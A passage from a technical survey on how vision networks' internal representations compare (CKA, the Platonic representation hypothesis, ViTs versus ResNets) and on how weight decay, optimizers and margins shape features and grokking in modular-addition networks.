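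Wide layers also inflate CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the expected CKA of unrelated activations is not zero and grows with the ratio of neurons to images. For random activations that vary equally in all directions, with d neurons and n images, it is roughly d/(n + d), or 0.43 for 768 neurons and 1,024 images. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias.

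A low CKA score between a convolutional network and a transformer may come partly from the measure itself. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can underestimate the similarity of layers of different types, such as convolutional and linear ones. In recurrent networks, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that scores from CKA and an older measure clustered by architecture. It is safer to ask which of two similar layers is closer to a third.

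### Raghu and colleagues' comparison

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared ViTs of several sizes with two ResNets, which are convolutional networks with skip connections. They trained most of the models on JFT-300M, a dataset of about 300 million labelled images. They computed CKA on 10,240 images in batches of 1,024, with a correction that removes most of the bias from width.

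Almost all layers within a ViT resembled each other, while a ResNet's layers fell into distinct stages, with much less similarity between early and late layers. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's, and the upper half resembled the next third. The last third of the ViT resembled no part of the ResNet, probably because those layers mainly process the class token, an extra vector whose final value determines the ViT's answer.

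To find out why the early layers differ, they measured how far away each attention head attends, averaged over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers of a ViT, some heads attend to nearby patches and others to the whole image, whereas the early layers of a ResNet receive information only from nearby pixels. They then ordered groups of heads from the ViT's first block from most local to most global and compared each group with the lower layers of the ResNet. The CKA fell steadily as the heads became more global. This comparison is safer because all the groups come from the same layer of the same network, and it is good evidence that early global attention produces different features.

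Whether a ViT develops local attention heads depends on how much data it is trained on. When Raghu and colleagues trained large ViTs on ImageNet alone, about 1.3 million photographs, the lower layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models performed much worse. A ViT seems to need many more images to learn the locality that a convolution has by design.

Removing the skip connections from a single ViT block split the network into two groups of layers, and those before the block no longer resembled those after it. Accuracy fell by 4 per cent when the block was in the middle of the network. Skip connections therefore account for much of the similarity between the ViT's layers, although they have less influence in ResNets.

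The second experiment compared how well the two networks preserve location. In the last layer of a ViT, each patch's vector still resembled the input patch at the same place, while a ResNet's vectors resembled wide areas of the image. Much of this difference came from how each network turns its last layer into a classification, rather than from attention. ResNets average over all positions, while the ViT used a class token. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT to average instead, its vectors became much less tied to their places.

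### Edges and colours near the input

Convolutional networks and transformers tend to learn similar features in their early layers, such as filters for edges at particular angles and for colour contrasts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) notes that oriented filters called Gabor filters are common in both artificial and biological vision. It also describes an experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) joined the early layers of one convolutional network to the later layers of another through a trained connecting layer. Early layers were more interchangeable than late ones, even between a network trained on objects and one trained on scenes.

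The statistics of photographs explain part of this. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and the similarity depends mostly on the distance and direction between them. The table of correlations between pixels is therefore nearly unchanged by shifts, and by the same algebra that gives circles for the 59 numbers, its principal components are waves (approximately, since a patch has borders). Any network that compresses small patches will tend to learn such waves, whatever its architecture. The red, green and blue values also mostly rise and fall together, so brightness is the strongest direction and colour contrasts are weaker ones.

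However, these waves fill the whole patch, while a Gabor filter is a wave that fades out a short way from its centre. Correlations alone do not confine the waves in this way. Olshausen and Field (1996) obtained confined waves by looking for a code in which only a few units are active for any given image. So even the best-known shared feature requires a preference for sparse codes, or something with the same effect, in addition to the data.

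Early features also need little data. Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs on fractions of JFT-300M and found that with 3 per cent of the images (10 per cent according to a figure caption), the lower layers were already very similar to those of the fully trained model. Higher layers and larger models needed far more data.

Networks that agree on photographs may not agree on other inputs. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) compared VGG-19, an older convolutional network, with three ViTs: CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT. On images of pure noise, no model's vectors could predict any other's. On simple textures, the three ViTs predicted one another well, but VGG-19 differed from them. On textures rich in meaning, and on objects, VGG-19 largely agreed with the ViTs. Agreement is thus strongest on images that resemble the networks' training data. The reason VGG-19 differs on simple textures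 is less clear, because it learned from class labels, CLIP from captions, DINOv2 from unlabelled images and iGPT by predicting pixels.

### How well trained networks respect shifts

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, asked whether convolutional networks really do respect shifts better after training. Let S_t be a shift by t pixels, where t can be a fraction. For a layer f whose output is again laid out like an image, shift the input by t, apply f and shift the output back. If f respects shifts, the result S₋ₜ f(S_t x) doesn't depend on t. The Lie derivative is its rate of change at t = 0, and the local equivariance error (LEE) is the average

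LEE(f) = E ‖ d/dt S₋ₜ f(S_t x) at t = 0 ‖² / (number of outputs).

The final class scores have no position, so they don't need to be shifted back. By the chain rule, the whole network's error is the sum of its layers' contributions, each multiplied by how much later layers amplify it.

Gruver and colleagues use fractional shifts because whole-pixel shifts hide the aliasing that nonlinear steps cause. They prove that aliasing adds an error for each wave in the image, proportional to the wave's squared strength times the squared change in its frequency. On the row of six pixels, striding doesn't change a wave of frequency 1, so that wave adds no error. Striding turns frequency 2 into −1 and frequency 3 into 0. Both frequencies change by 3, so each wave adds an error proportional to 9 times its squared strength.

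In the ViTs, the largest single source of error was the first step, which cuts the image into patches. In the convolutional networks, much of the error came from striding and the nonlinear steps.

They then measured 410 pretrained classifiers, including convolutional networks, ViTs and Mixers, which pass information between patches through fully connected layers instead of attention. More accurate models had lower LEE. Among equally accurate models, convolutional networks did not differ significantly from the others, and some transformers were closer to shift-equivariant than most convolutional networks. Two other measures, with shifts of up to 10 pixels, showed similar trends, which eases the concern that LEE might be low simply because a model's outputs vary little.

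In all the models, the learned shift symmetry was also weaker on test images than on training images, and weaker still on medical images of tissue and retinas. Convolutional networks lost about as much of the symmetry as transformers did, though they should have lost less if convolution guaranteed it.

Rotation is a stricter test because neither standard convolutional networks nor standard transformers have rotation symmetry built in. Gruver and colleagues took a ViT pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images and fine-tuned it on randomly rotated handwritten digits. Its error was 1.14 per cent, compared with 0.68 per cent for the best network designed to respect rotations and 2.28 per cent for an early one. Training on many rotated examples can therefore bring a network close to the accuracy of one with the symmetry built in, though this ViT had the advantage of pretraining.

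These results don't contradict those of Raghu and colleagues. Two networks' outputs can respect shifts equally well while their inner layers arrange the images differently, just as two networks can compute every sum correctly with different internal geometry.

### What else changes with the architecture

A ViT and a convolutional network from the usual public sources seldom differ only in architecture, and Gruver and colleagues' case studies show how much the other differences matter. ResNeXt-50 is almost the same network as ResNet-50. With its architecture unchanged, a newer training recipe or pretraining on far more images lowered its shift error about as much as adding BlurPool did for ResNet-50. The newer recipe relies on augmentation that blends pairs of training images or pastes part of one into another, which has no obvious connection with shifts.

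Researchers also usually train the two architectures with different optimizers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for ResNets and Adam for ViTs. The ViT paper used Adam for both after a test on JFT-300M. In that test, the smaller ResNet's average accuracy on five later tasks was 89.33 per cent after training with Adam and 88.79 per cent after SGD. The test did not compare geometry. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) treats architecture and optimizer separately and uses CKA to follow ResNets and ViTs through training.

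The training objective is probably the most important confound. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) concludes that how consistent the similarity between two models is across image datasets depends mainly on their objectives. Some later studies therefore vary the objective. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses 35 models trained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks and transformers, each trained with and without labels. It treats two hybrids as separate families: ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with features borrowed from transformers, and Swin, a transformer with features borrowed from convolution.

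*Measuring the Measures* (2025) uses a similar design, and both studies test which similarity measures can distinguish the families, whereas most work uses the measures to compare networks. The test is useful because a high score from a measure that can't separate known families is not evidence that two networks are alike. Some confounds may remain, because the weights in *Measuring the Measures* come from several public collections, whose models were probably trained with different augmentation and optimization.

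### One dictionary for several networks

CKA gives one number per pair of layers and does not identify which features the networks share. A sparse autoencoder can help identify them by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then look at which images activate each direction.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one such dictionary on several vision models at once, so the same few active features must reconstruct every model's activations. Many features were active for the same images in every model, and these shared features accounted for much of the reconstruction. They ranged from colours, shapes and textures to object parts and faces. DINOv2 also had features of its own.

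The method favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct several models contributes more than one that helps reconstruct a single model. The joint dictionary recovered a significant fraction of the features that separate dictionaries find, but it also contained shared features that none of the separate ones had. These may be real features that are too weak to detect in a single model, or products of joint training.

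A shared dictionary also compares less than CKA does. Two networks count as sharing a feature if the same images activate it in both, even if its direction lies at quite different angles to the other directions in each network. So two networks can share features and still have different geometry.

There is little evidence about which features are specific to one architecture. DINOv2 is a ViT trained on unlabelled images, so features found only in it could come from its objective or data as easily as from its architecture. As evidence of shared features, Huh and colleagues cite the "Rosetta neurons" of Dravid and colleagues (2023), single neurons that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. A more direct test would be to train a ResNet and a ViT with the same images, objective, augmentation and optimizer, fit one dictionary to both, and count the features that only one network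 uses. The test should include several random initializations of each architecture, since two ResNets may also differ from each other.

### The case for convergence

Huh and colleagues argue that these differences will shrink. According to their Platonic representation hypothesis, networks with different architectures, objectives and kinds of data converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) states the idea more strongly, describing architecture, training and kind of input as having minimal influence on the final representation.

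The main evidence on vision comes from 78 models with varied architectures, objectives and training sets. Huh and colleagues measured how many of 19 standard transfer tasks each model could handle, and how similar the models were to one another on photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks were more alike, while weak models differed in many ways. They propose three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to contain the best representation, and deep networks favour simple solutions. The last cause is an inductive bias, so even this account does not attribute the similarity to data alone.

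Their mathematical argument resembles the one about months. Some networks are trained to tell whether two observations occurred near each other. With enough capacity, such a network gives two observations vectors whose inner product equals the log of a ratio, plus a constant. The ratio is how often the observations occur together divided by how often they would by chance. If images and captions both record the same events one to one, an image network and a text network should learn the same shape, up to rotation. The one-to-one assumption is strong, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, because a caption leaves out most of what its picture shows.

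Huh and colleagues compared image and text models using mutual nearest neighbours instead of CKA. For each image–caption pair, they found the k closest images according to the vision model and the k closest captions according to the language model. The score is the share of neighbours in the two sets that come from the same pairs. With k = 10 and 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia, better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or mostly disagreement.

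Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with more candidates from which to draw neighbours:

| Candidates | Score for k = 10 | Score for k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

When there are few candidates, two models can agree on the nearest match because neither has a closer option. With millions of candidates, a vision model's nearest match for a car may be another car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them. They also found that the gain from better language models levels off for recent ones.

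This criticism applies mainly to comparisons between image and text models, and less to comparisons between convolutional networks and transformers. Agreement between models trained on the same kind of data stayed stable as the number of candidates grew. This suggests that vision models share more than categories, although they are often trained on similar data.

Gröger and colleagues object to the measures instead. They pair images with random captions many times and recompute the score each time. They set scores that shuffled data often reach to zero and rescale the rest so that perfect agreement is still 1. They apply the same correction to the common practice of reporting the best score across all pairs of layers, which favours deep models because they have more pairs. After this correction, similarity largely stopped growing with model size for CKA and related measures. The models still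 agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Koepke and colleagues reply that with about 1,000 items, even the ten nearest neighbours reflect only broad categories.

Newer evidence is mixed. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares models using, for each word or image class, the internal vector that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's vectors onto another's, including for words left out of the fit and between vision and language models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ranks possible standards of agreement by strictness and concludes that the training procedure and the objective determine which standards independently trained models reliably meet.

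### When convergence has a proof

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain in detail a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear steps. If two such networks train with SGD on the same data, every layer of one ends up matching every layer of the other, up to rotation and scale. This holds even if the networks differ in width and depth and receive the data through different invertible linear maps.

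Suppose a two-layer linear network must reproduce two noisy numbers, x₁ and x₂. Network A receives both unchanged, and network B receives x₁ multiplied by 4. B's middle layer can hold g·x₁ for any nonzero g, because a first weight of g/4 and a second weight of 1/g always give back x₁. Infinitely many networks therefore fit the data equally well, but their middle layers have different geometry.

Weight decay minimizes the sum of the two squared weights, (g/z)² + (1/g)², where z is the scale of the input. The minimum is at g = √z, so network A's middle layer holds (x₁, x₂) and network B's holds (2x₁, x₂). Inputs that form a circle in A's middle layer form an ellipse in B's. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the CKA between the two layers is 0.86.

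SGD works differently. Its random steps act like a small penalty on the average squared gradient. If the inputs have equal variance and the noise is equally strong in both outputs, the penalty is proportional to

2(g₁² + g₂²) + (z₁² + z₂²)(1/g₁² + 1/g₂²),

which is smallest when g₁ = g₂, whatever the scales z₁ and z₂ are. Networks A and B then have middle layers of the same shape and differ only in overall size. The data and the architecture allow every value of g, and the optimizer's noise selects one shape.

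Ziyin and Chuang list six ways in which the match fails:

- Weight decay, as in the example.
- Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise. It preserves certain differences between the weights of neighbouring layers, so the networks keep traces of their starting points.
- Different transformations of the labels for the two networks.
- Training that stops at a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes but the loss is not at its minimum.
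- Features that only one network's data contain.
- A shared solution so sharply curved that SGD, with steps of finite size, cannot settle there.

The theorem does not directly cover a ResNet and a ViT. It treats everything around the linear layers as fixed invertible maps, but striding discards information and attention is not linear. It also requires the errors that remain after training to be independent of the inputs, which is unlikely for images. Ziyin and Chuang note that real models reach a CKA of only around 0.2, where 1 is a perfect score. Still, weight decay is standard in training both kinds of vision model. If the linear case is any guide, weight decay alone would keep two networks from matching exactly when they receive differently scaled versions of the same images, even with identical architectures.

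## Vary weight decay and the scale of the weights

In the linear networks that Ziyin and Chuang discuss, weight decay determined how far the middle layer stretched each input. Networks that learn modular addition are also trained with weight decay, which is often much stronger than usual. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 0.01 as a common setting and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 for language models, whereas Zhong and colleagues used 2.

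### Rotation leaves the penalty unchanged

Elhage and colleagues observed that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, does not change the network's answers. The rotation also preserves the sum of squared weights, for the same reason that rotation did not affect the L2 penalty in Ng's classifier. Weight decay therefore does not favor aligning the circles with particular coordinates of the residual stream.

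Weight decay can reduce the number of dimensions a network uses without choosing coordinates for them. Suppose two matrices, A followed by B, must together produce a fixed linear map M, whose singular values s₁, s₂ and so on are its strengths along separate directions. The sum of squared weights is smallest when A and B each have strength √s_i along direction i, and it then equals 2Σs_i. Rotating the space between A and B doesn't change this sum. But the penalty on M is now a sum of strengths rather than of their squares, which tends to push weak directions to zero.

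*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) shows a related effect in a toy model that represents n features in m dimensions, with m much smaller than n. Storing all the features requires them to share dimensions, which is called superposition. With small weight decay, nearly all features kept a vector longer than one half. With large decay, only a fraction of about m/n did, or roughly one feature per dimension. The amount of sharing changed smoothly with the decay, whatever the distribution of feature frequencies in the data.

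### Why a ReLU neuron is different

A layer of ReLU neurons cannot rotate freely, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. The ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged.

In such a layer, weight decay does act on individual neurons. Consider a neuron v · ReLU(w · x), with input weights w and one output weight v. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so multiplying w by α and dividing v by α does not change the function. The penalty, with the usual factor of one half, becomes

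½(α²‖w‖² + v²/α²),

which is smallest at α² = |v|/‖w‖, where it equals |v| · ‖w‖. For example, norms of 4 and 1 cost (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5. Norms of 2 and 2 cost (4 + 4)/2 = 4, and the neuron computes the same function.

*PathProx* (2022) uses this fact to replace the weight decay objective with an equivalent one whose penalty is the sum of |v_k| · ‖w_k‖ over all neurons k. This is an L1 penalty on the neurons' strengths, where a neuron's strength is |v| · ‖w‖. Splitting a neuron of strength 4 into two identical neurons of strength 2 leaves the penalty at 4. If training adjusted only the output weights, the penalty would be v²/2 per neuron and the same split would halve it, so weight decay would favour spreading strength over many neurons.

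Weight decay penalizes aligned neurons less than neurons that point in different directions. Suppose a neuron's penalty is the norm of its input weights times the size of its output weight. Two neurons with input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and output weights of 1 then have a total penalty of 2. On inputs where both are active, they compute x₁ + x₂, which a single neuron with input weights (1, 1) and an output weight of 1 computes with a penalty of 1.41. The single neuron gives different results on inputs where only one of the original two is active, so it can replace them only if the network still fits the training data.

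Several lines of work find that weight decay favours few neurons, and *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) extends the theory to networks with many outputs. In a network with one input, each ReLU neuron adds one bend to a piecewise linear function, and *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) shows that weight decay favours functions with few bends. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) measures a function's complexity by the smallest possible sum of the neurons' strengths, regardless of the network's width.

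Depth strengthens the effect. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) analyses networks made of parallel subnetworks with L layers each, in which the penalty on a subnetwork of strength a is proportional to a^(2/L). With four layers, the penalty is 4 units for one subnetwork of strength 16 and 5.7 for two of strength 8, so splitting now increases the penalty. All of this depends on the scaling property of the ReLU, which smoother functions such as GeLU satisfy only approximately.

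A neuron's strength depends on the length of w, which does not change when the residual stream rotates. The penalty can therefore determine which neurons handle which circle, but not how the circles are oriented in the residual stream.

### Activation functions and energy costs

The activation function can also align features with neurons without weight decay. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests this by changing which directions the activation function singles out. One such function rotates the vector, applies the usual function to each coordinate, and rotates back. The activations clustered only around the new directions, not the coordinate axes. Elementwise functions such as Tanh single out neurons because they act on one coordinate at a time, so a feature that aligns with a neuron in an ordinary network need not reflect anything in the data.

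*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) continues this work by isolating the activation function as a cause of special directions. It lists normalizers, initializers, regularizers and optimizers as other possible sources. The residual stream has no elementwise activation function of its own, so the activation function explanation applies to neurons rather than embeddings.

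A similar argument in neuroscience relies on the fact that firing rates cannot be negative. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) combines this constraint with a penalty on activity and derives that each neuron responds to a single factor. Suppose two independent quantities x and y each range from −1 to 1. A neuron that carries x needs a baseline of 1 to stay non-negative. A neuron that carries (x + y)/√2 needs a baseline of 1.41, because x and y can both be −1, and the higher baseline uses more energy. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) likewise states that activity energy is lowest when neurons align with the task's factors.

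The same calculation shows that mixing frequencies raises a neuron's activity, while changing its phase makes little difference. Within one circle, every direction carries a cosine with a minimum close to −1, so all directions need about the same baseline. But two neurons that each mix the waves of frequencies 17 and 3 (mod 59) need baselines of 1.27 and 1.39. Their average squared activity totals about 4.5, compared with 3 for two neurons that carry one wave each. A penalty on squared activity would therefore favour one frequency per neuron without fixing the neuron's phase. This is only an analogy for Zhong and colleagues' networks, which were trained with a penalty on weights rather than activity, though their neurons face similar constraints.

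### L2 regularization and decoupled weight decay

There are two common ways to shrink weights, and they are equivalent for plain stochastic gradient descent. L2 regularization adds a penalty to the loss, which adds λθ to the gradient g of each weight θ. Decoupled weight decay leaves the gradient alone and shrinks the weight directly. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that the equivalence already fails with momentum, and it fails more seriously with Adam:

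- Adam with L2: θ ← θ − η · m/√v, where m and v are running averages of (g + λθ) and of its square
- AdamW: θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η · m/√v, where m and v are computed from g alone

Here η is the learning rate, and the formulas leave out small corrections. Suppose λ = 0.01 and two weights of size 1 have gradients that fluctuate around zero, with typical sizes of 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Adam with L2 pulls the first weight towards zero by about 0.01η and the second by about 0.1η. AdamW shrinks both by 0.01η.

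Adam with L2 and AdamW also lead to different solutions. When the weights stop changing under Adam with L2, g = −λθ for every weight, as at a minimum of the loss plus the squared penalty. AdamW does not minimize such a penalty. If a weight's gradient stays constant, m/√v is +1 or −1, and the weight stops moving only when it reaches 1/λ in size. The analysis in *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) suggests that AdamW minimizes the loss with every weight limited to 1/λ in size, although it does not prove that training converges to that solution. With Zhong and colleagues' setting of λ = 2, the limit would be 0.5.

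Limiting each weight separately confines the weights to a box, which changes under rotation, while the squared penalty is the same in every direction. AdamW's decay step does not prefer any direction on its own, but combining it with Adam's separate scaling of each weight produces the box.

The best evidence that the choice between L2 and decoupled weight decay changes geometry comes from image classifiers. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) studies neural collapse, a pattern in which the last-layer vectors of each class shrink to a single point and these points spread out symmetrically. Adam with L2 reached it, while AdamW, which uses decoupled decay, did not. A further experiment held the total decay at 0.0005 and gradually shifted it between the two forms. The L2 part proved critical for neural collapse, but validation accuracy was similar throughout.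 A theorem supports this result by showing that decoupled decay rules out a condition that neural collapse requires, though it covers only a simplified optimizer that uses just the sign of the gradient.

The comparison between the Clock and the Pizza also involves different training procedures. Zhong and colleagues used AdamW, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used Adam with a small L2 penalty. These procedures could favour different shapes even if the data and architecture were identical.

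### What maximizing the margin predicts

Morwani and colleagues derive the features of an addition network from its margin. They study a network with one hidden layer in which neuron i adds

(u_a + v_b)² · w_c

to the logit of c, where u, v and w are lists of p weights. Doubling all the weights multiplies the margin by 8, so a comparison only makes sense at a fixed total size. They measure the size of the network as (Σ‖ω_i‖³)^(1/3), where ω_i collects all the weights of neuron i. For this activation function, the cubes make splitting a neuron free, as the ordinary squares do for a ReLU.

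Their theorem covers networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons that have the largest possible margin on the complete table. Each neuron in such a network uses a single frequency. Its waves for u, v and w have equal amplitude, and the phase of w is the sum of the phases of u and v. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

The single frequency follows from a formula for the neuron's average margin, in which the wrong answers count equally. It is proportional to

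Σ_k û(k) · v̂(k) · ŵ(−k),

where û(k) is the strength and phase of frequency k in u. Each term multiplies three amplitudes. If a neuron splits its squared weights evenly between two frequencies, each amplitude falls by a factor of √2, so each term falls by 2.83. Two such terms add up to only 0.71 of what a single frequency gives. The phase rule has the same origin, because each term also contains the cosine of the phase of u plus the phase of v minus the phase of w.

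The optimal network gives every wrong answer the same logit, lower than the right answer's. A list of logits with one high entry and the rest equal contains all frequencies at equal strength, so the network cannot leave any out.

This tie also bears on the disc and the torus, though the theorem is not stated in those terms. If u and v had the same phase in every neuron, the contribution of frequency k would contain the factor 1 + cos(2πk(a − b)/p), which differs between frequencies and so breaks the tie. In a network with the largest margin, the difference between the two phases must therefore vary enough across neurons for these effects to cancel, and such neurons form a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a torus when they concatenated the embeddings, which gives each neuron separate weights for a and b, as in the theorem. The theorem does not apply to networks that add the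 embeddings.

Margin maximization does not explain why most transformers use only three to five frequencies. The theorem predicts that networks will use every frequency, as McCracken and colleagues found in one-layer networks without an embedding table. The result supports their view that the embedding table itself reduces the number of frequencies.

Morwani and colleagues tested their predictions by training networks. With their own norm and squared activations, almost all of each neuron's weight ended up at one frequency. In a ReLU network with ordinary L2 regularization and p = 71, about 90 per cent was at the strongest frequency. They also constructed weights that fit every sum without using single frequencies, so fitting the table is not enough to produce single-frequency neurons. These weights have a smaller margin.

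Wei and colleagues (2019) linked the margin to training by proving that the best weights under regularization approach the largest margin as the regularization strength shrinks to zero. Applying this result to trained networks assumes that training finds the global optimum, and Zhong and colleagues' weight decay of 2 is far from zero. Weight decay is not strictly necessary for training to favor large margins. Lyu and Li (2019) showed that plain gradient descent on networks with the same scaling property also tends to increase the margin once the data are fitted, although it may not reach the largest possible margin.

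### What happens after memorization

The margin theory describes where training should end, and *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) explains the path there from a memorized table. It illustrates this with a two-weight model, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained only on 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights first move to about (0, 2), which fits the example but gives 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then moves them along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to about (1, 1), the shortest vector on that line, where the model adds correctly.

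Musat proves that larger networks behave similarly when weight decay is very small, steps are infinitely small and the loss is the squared error. Near the set of weights that fit the data perfectly, the gradient of the loss points straight at the set, so only weight decay moves the weights along it, in the direction that shortens the weight vector fastest. In small networks trained on modular addition, the actual updates matched this direction best during grokking.

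Musat ran a simulation for p = 37, with 512 ReLU neurons and 70 per cent of the table for training, that changed only the embedding and kept the output layer at its best value throughout. In five runs, test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and reached 100 per cent after about 2,000. In the run examined, the numbers lay on circles in perpendicular planes, and different circles used different groups of neurons. The simulation did not use Adam, so features can line up with neurons without it, and the ReLU and the squared penalty are enough in this case.

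*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) reaches the same two-stage picture but notes that it does not carry over directly to classification. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the network can always lower the loss by making its logits larger, so there are no finite weights that minimize the loss for training to move along. Zhong and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues, and most others trained with cross-entropy.

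Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, show that features can still improve in that case while the loss barely changes. They trained 20 ReLU networks with p = 31. From update 4,500 to 12,000, a period they had chosen in advance, the training loss varied by less than 8 per cent, but accuracy on held-out sums rose from zero to above 90 per cent. The share of neuron activity that depends only on a + b rose from about 2 to 12 per cent. They used normalized updates related to the optimizer Muon, so these numbers may not apply to AdamW.

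Weight decay probably does not determine which frequencies a network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a lottery in which frequencies compete inside each neuron, and the winner depends on how large each frequency is at initialization and how well its phases already match. Weight decay later prunes the losing frequencies, as it seems to prune the accompanying pizzas.

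### Speed and geometry in experiments

Most experiments on weight decay measure how soon a network generalizes. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, fitted the delay under AdamW with the formula

delay ≈ log(V_mem/V*) / (2κηλ),

where V_mem is the sum of squared weights at memorization, V* is the value at which test accuracy jumps, and κ is about 0.24 for a one-layer transformer. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, V falls by a factor of 2.7 in roughly 2,100 steps. After calibration on one setting, the formula predicted 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7 per cent. When they froze the size of the weights or switched off weight decay at the moment of memorization, none of six runs generalized, whereas all three ordinary runs did.

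The initial scale of the weights also affects when a network generalizes. According to earlier theory that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan summarize, a network that starts from weights of scale α switches to a generalizing solution after a time of order log(α)/λ, because larger weights have further to shrink.

Weight decay was unnecessary when the size was constrained from the start. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) rescaled every vector in the residual stream to length 1 and also normalized the unembedding. The task was addition mod 113, with ten random starts per design. At a learning rate of 0.0001, networks with ordinary layer normalization generalized after 54,160 epochs on average, while the constrained networks took 2,400 with weight decay and 2,480 without it. The constraint acts before the network has memorized anything. Freezing a network that has already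 memorized fixes the large weights it memorized with, so weight decay is necessary in that setup.

In every successful design, keeping only the five strongest frequencies in the final network preserved more than 99 per cent of accuracy. But the designs differed in how much neuron activity a single frequency in a + b could explain. That share reached about 54 per cent with layer normalization and 63 per cent in the constrained network without weight decay, but never exceeded about 29 per cent in the constrained network with weight decay. These shares are hard to interpret as measures of purity. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan calculate that even the network with the largest margin in the theorem above would have only 40 per cent of its activity in functions of a + b, because squaring also produces waves in a − b, 2a and 2b.

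Yildirim describes the Pizza as a fragmented solution that relies on memorization and expects the constraint to favour the Clock. The experiments do not test this, because both algorithms produce waves in a + b. Constant attention, which Zhong and colleagues associate with the Pizza, also removed the delay in all ten runs with layer normalization.

Normalization could still change how the Pizza works. For 30 + 1 (mod 59), the factors on Model A's three main circles were 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39, which add up to 0.91, compared with 3 for 15 + 15. If the circles have equal size and the stream holds nothing else, scaling the combined vector to length 1 changes these sums to 1.53 and 1.73. The two pairs are then almost equally easy, and the logits depend much less on a − b. A normalized Pizza could therefore produce outputs like a Clock's. None of the normalization studies here measured distance irrelevance,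 so this is a prediction.

The position of layer normalization also matters. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, placed it at different points of a one-layer transformer. The networks generalized soonest when only the input to the ReLU layer was normalized. They did not generalize within 10,000 epochs when only the vectors from which attention computes its weights were normalized. The variants in their main comparison all ended with embeddings made of a few waves, so the position affected how quickly networks generalized much more than whether circles formed. Their measure of periodic structure cannot distinguish a disc from a torus.

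They also found that stronger weight decay produced earlier generalization and more compressible features, with the variance of the final vectors concentrated in fewer directions. A related experiment shows how easily a change of scale can also change the weight decay. Earlier researchers multiplied the logits by a constant α and divided the learning rate by α² to keep the steps comparable. That correction suits gradient descent with squared error, but AdamW already removes most of the effect of α on the step. Because AdamW multiplies its decay by the learning rate, the correction also weakened the decay for large α. Large α slowed generalization with the correction but sped it up when the learning rate was left unchanged.

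Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, separated the parts of the spherical design for addition mod 113. They switched the projection to unit length, the normalization of the unembedding, the logit scale and weight decay on and off in all 16 combinations, with ten runs each. With weight decay on, the mean epochs at which successful runs passed 95 per cent test accuracy were:

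| Unembedding normalized | Logit scale | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 44,100 (2 of 10 runs) | 4,500 |
| No | 10 | 21,900 | 2,760 |
| Yes | 1 | 24,680 | 660 |
| Yes | 10 | 9,420 | 820 |

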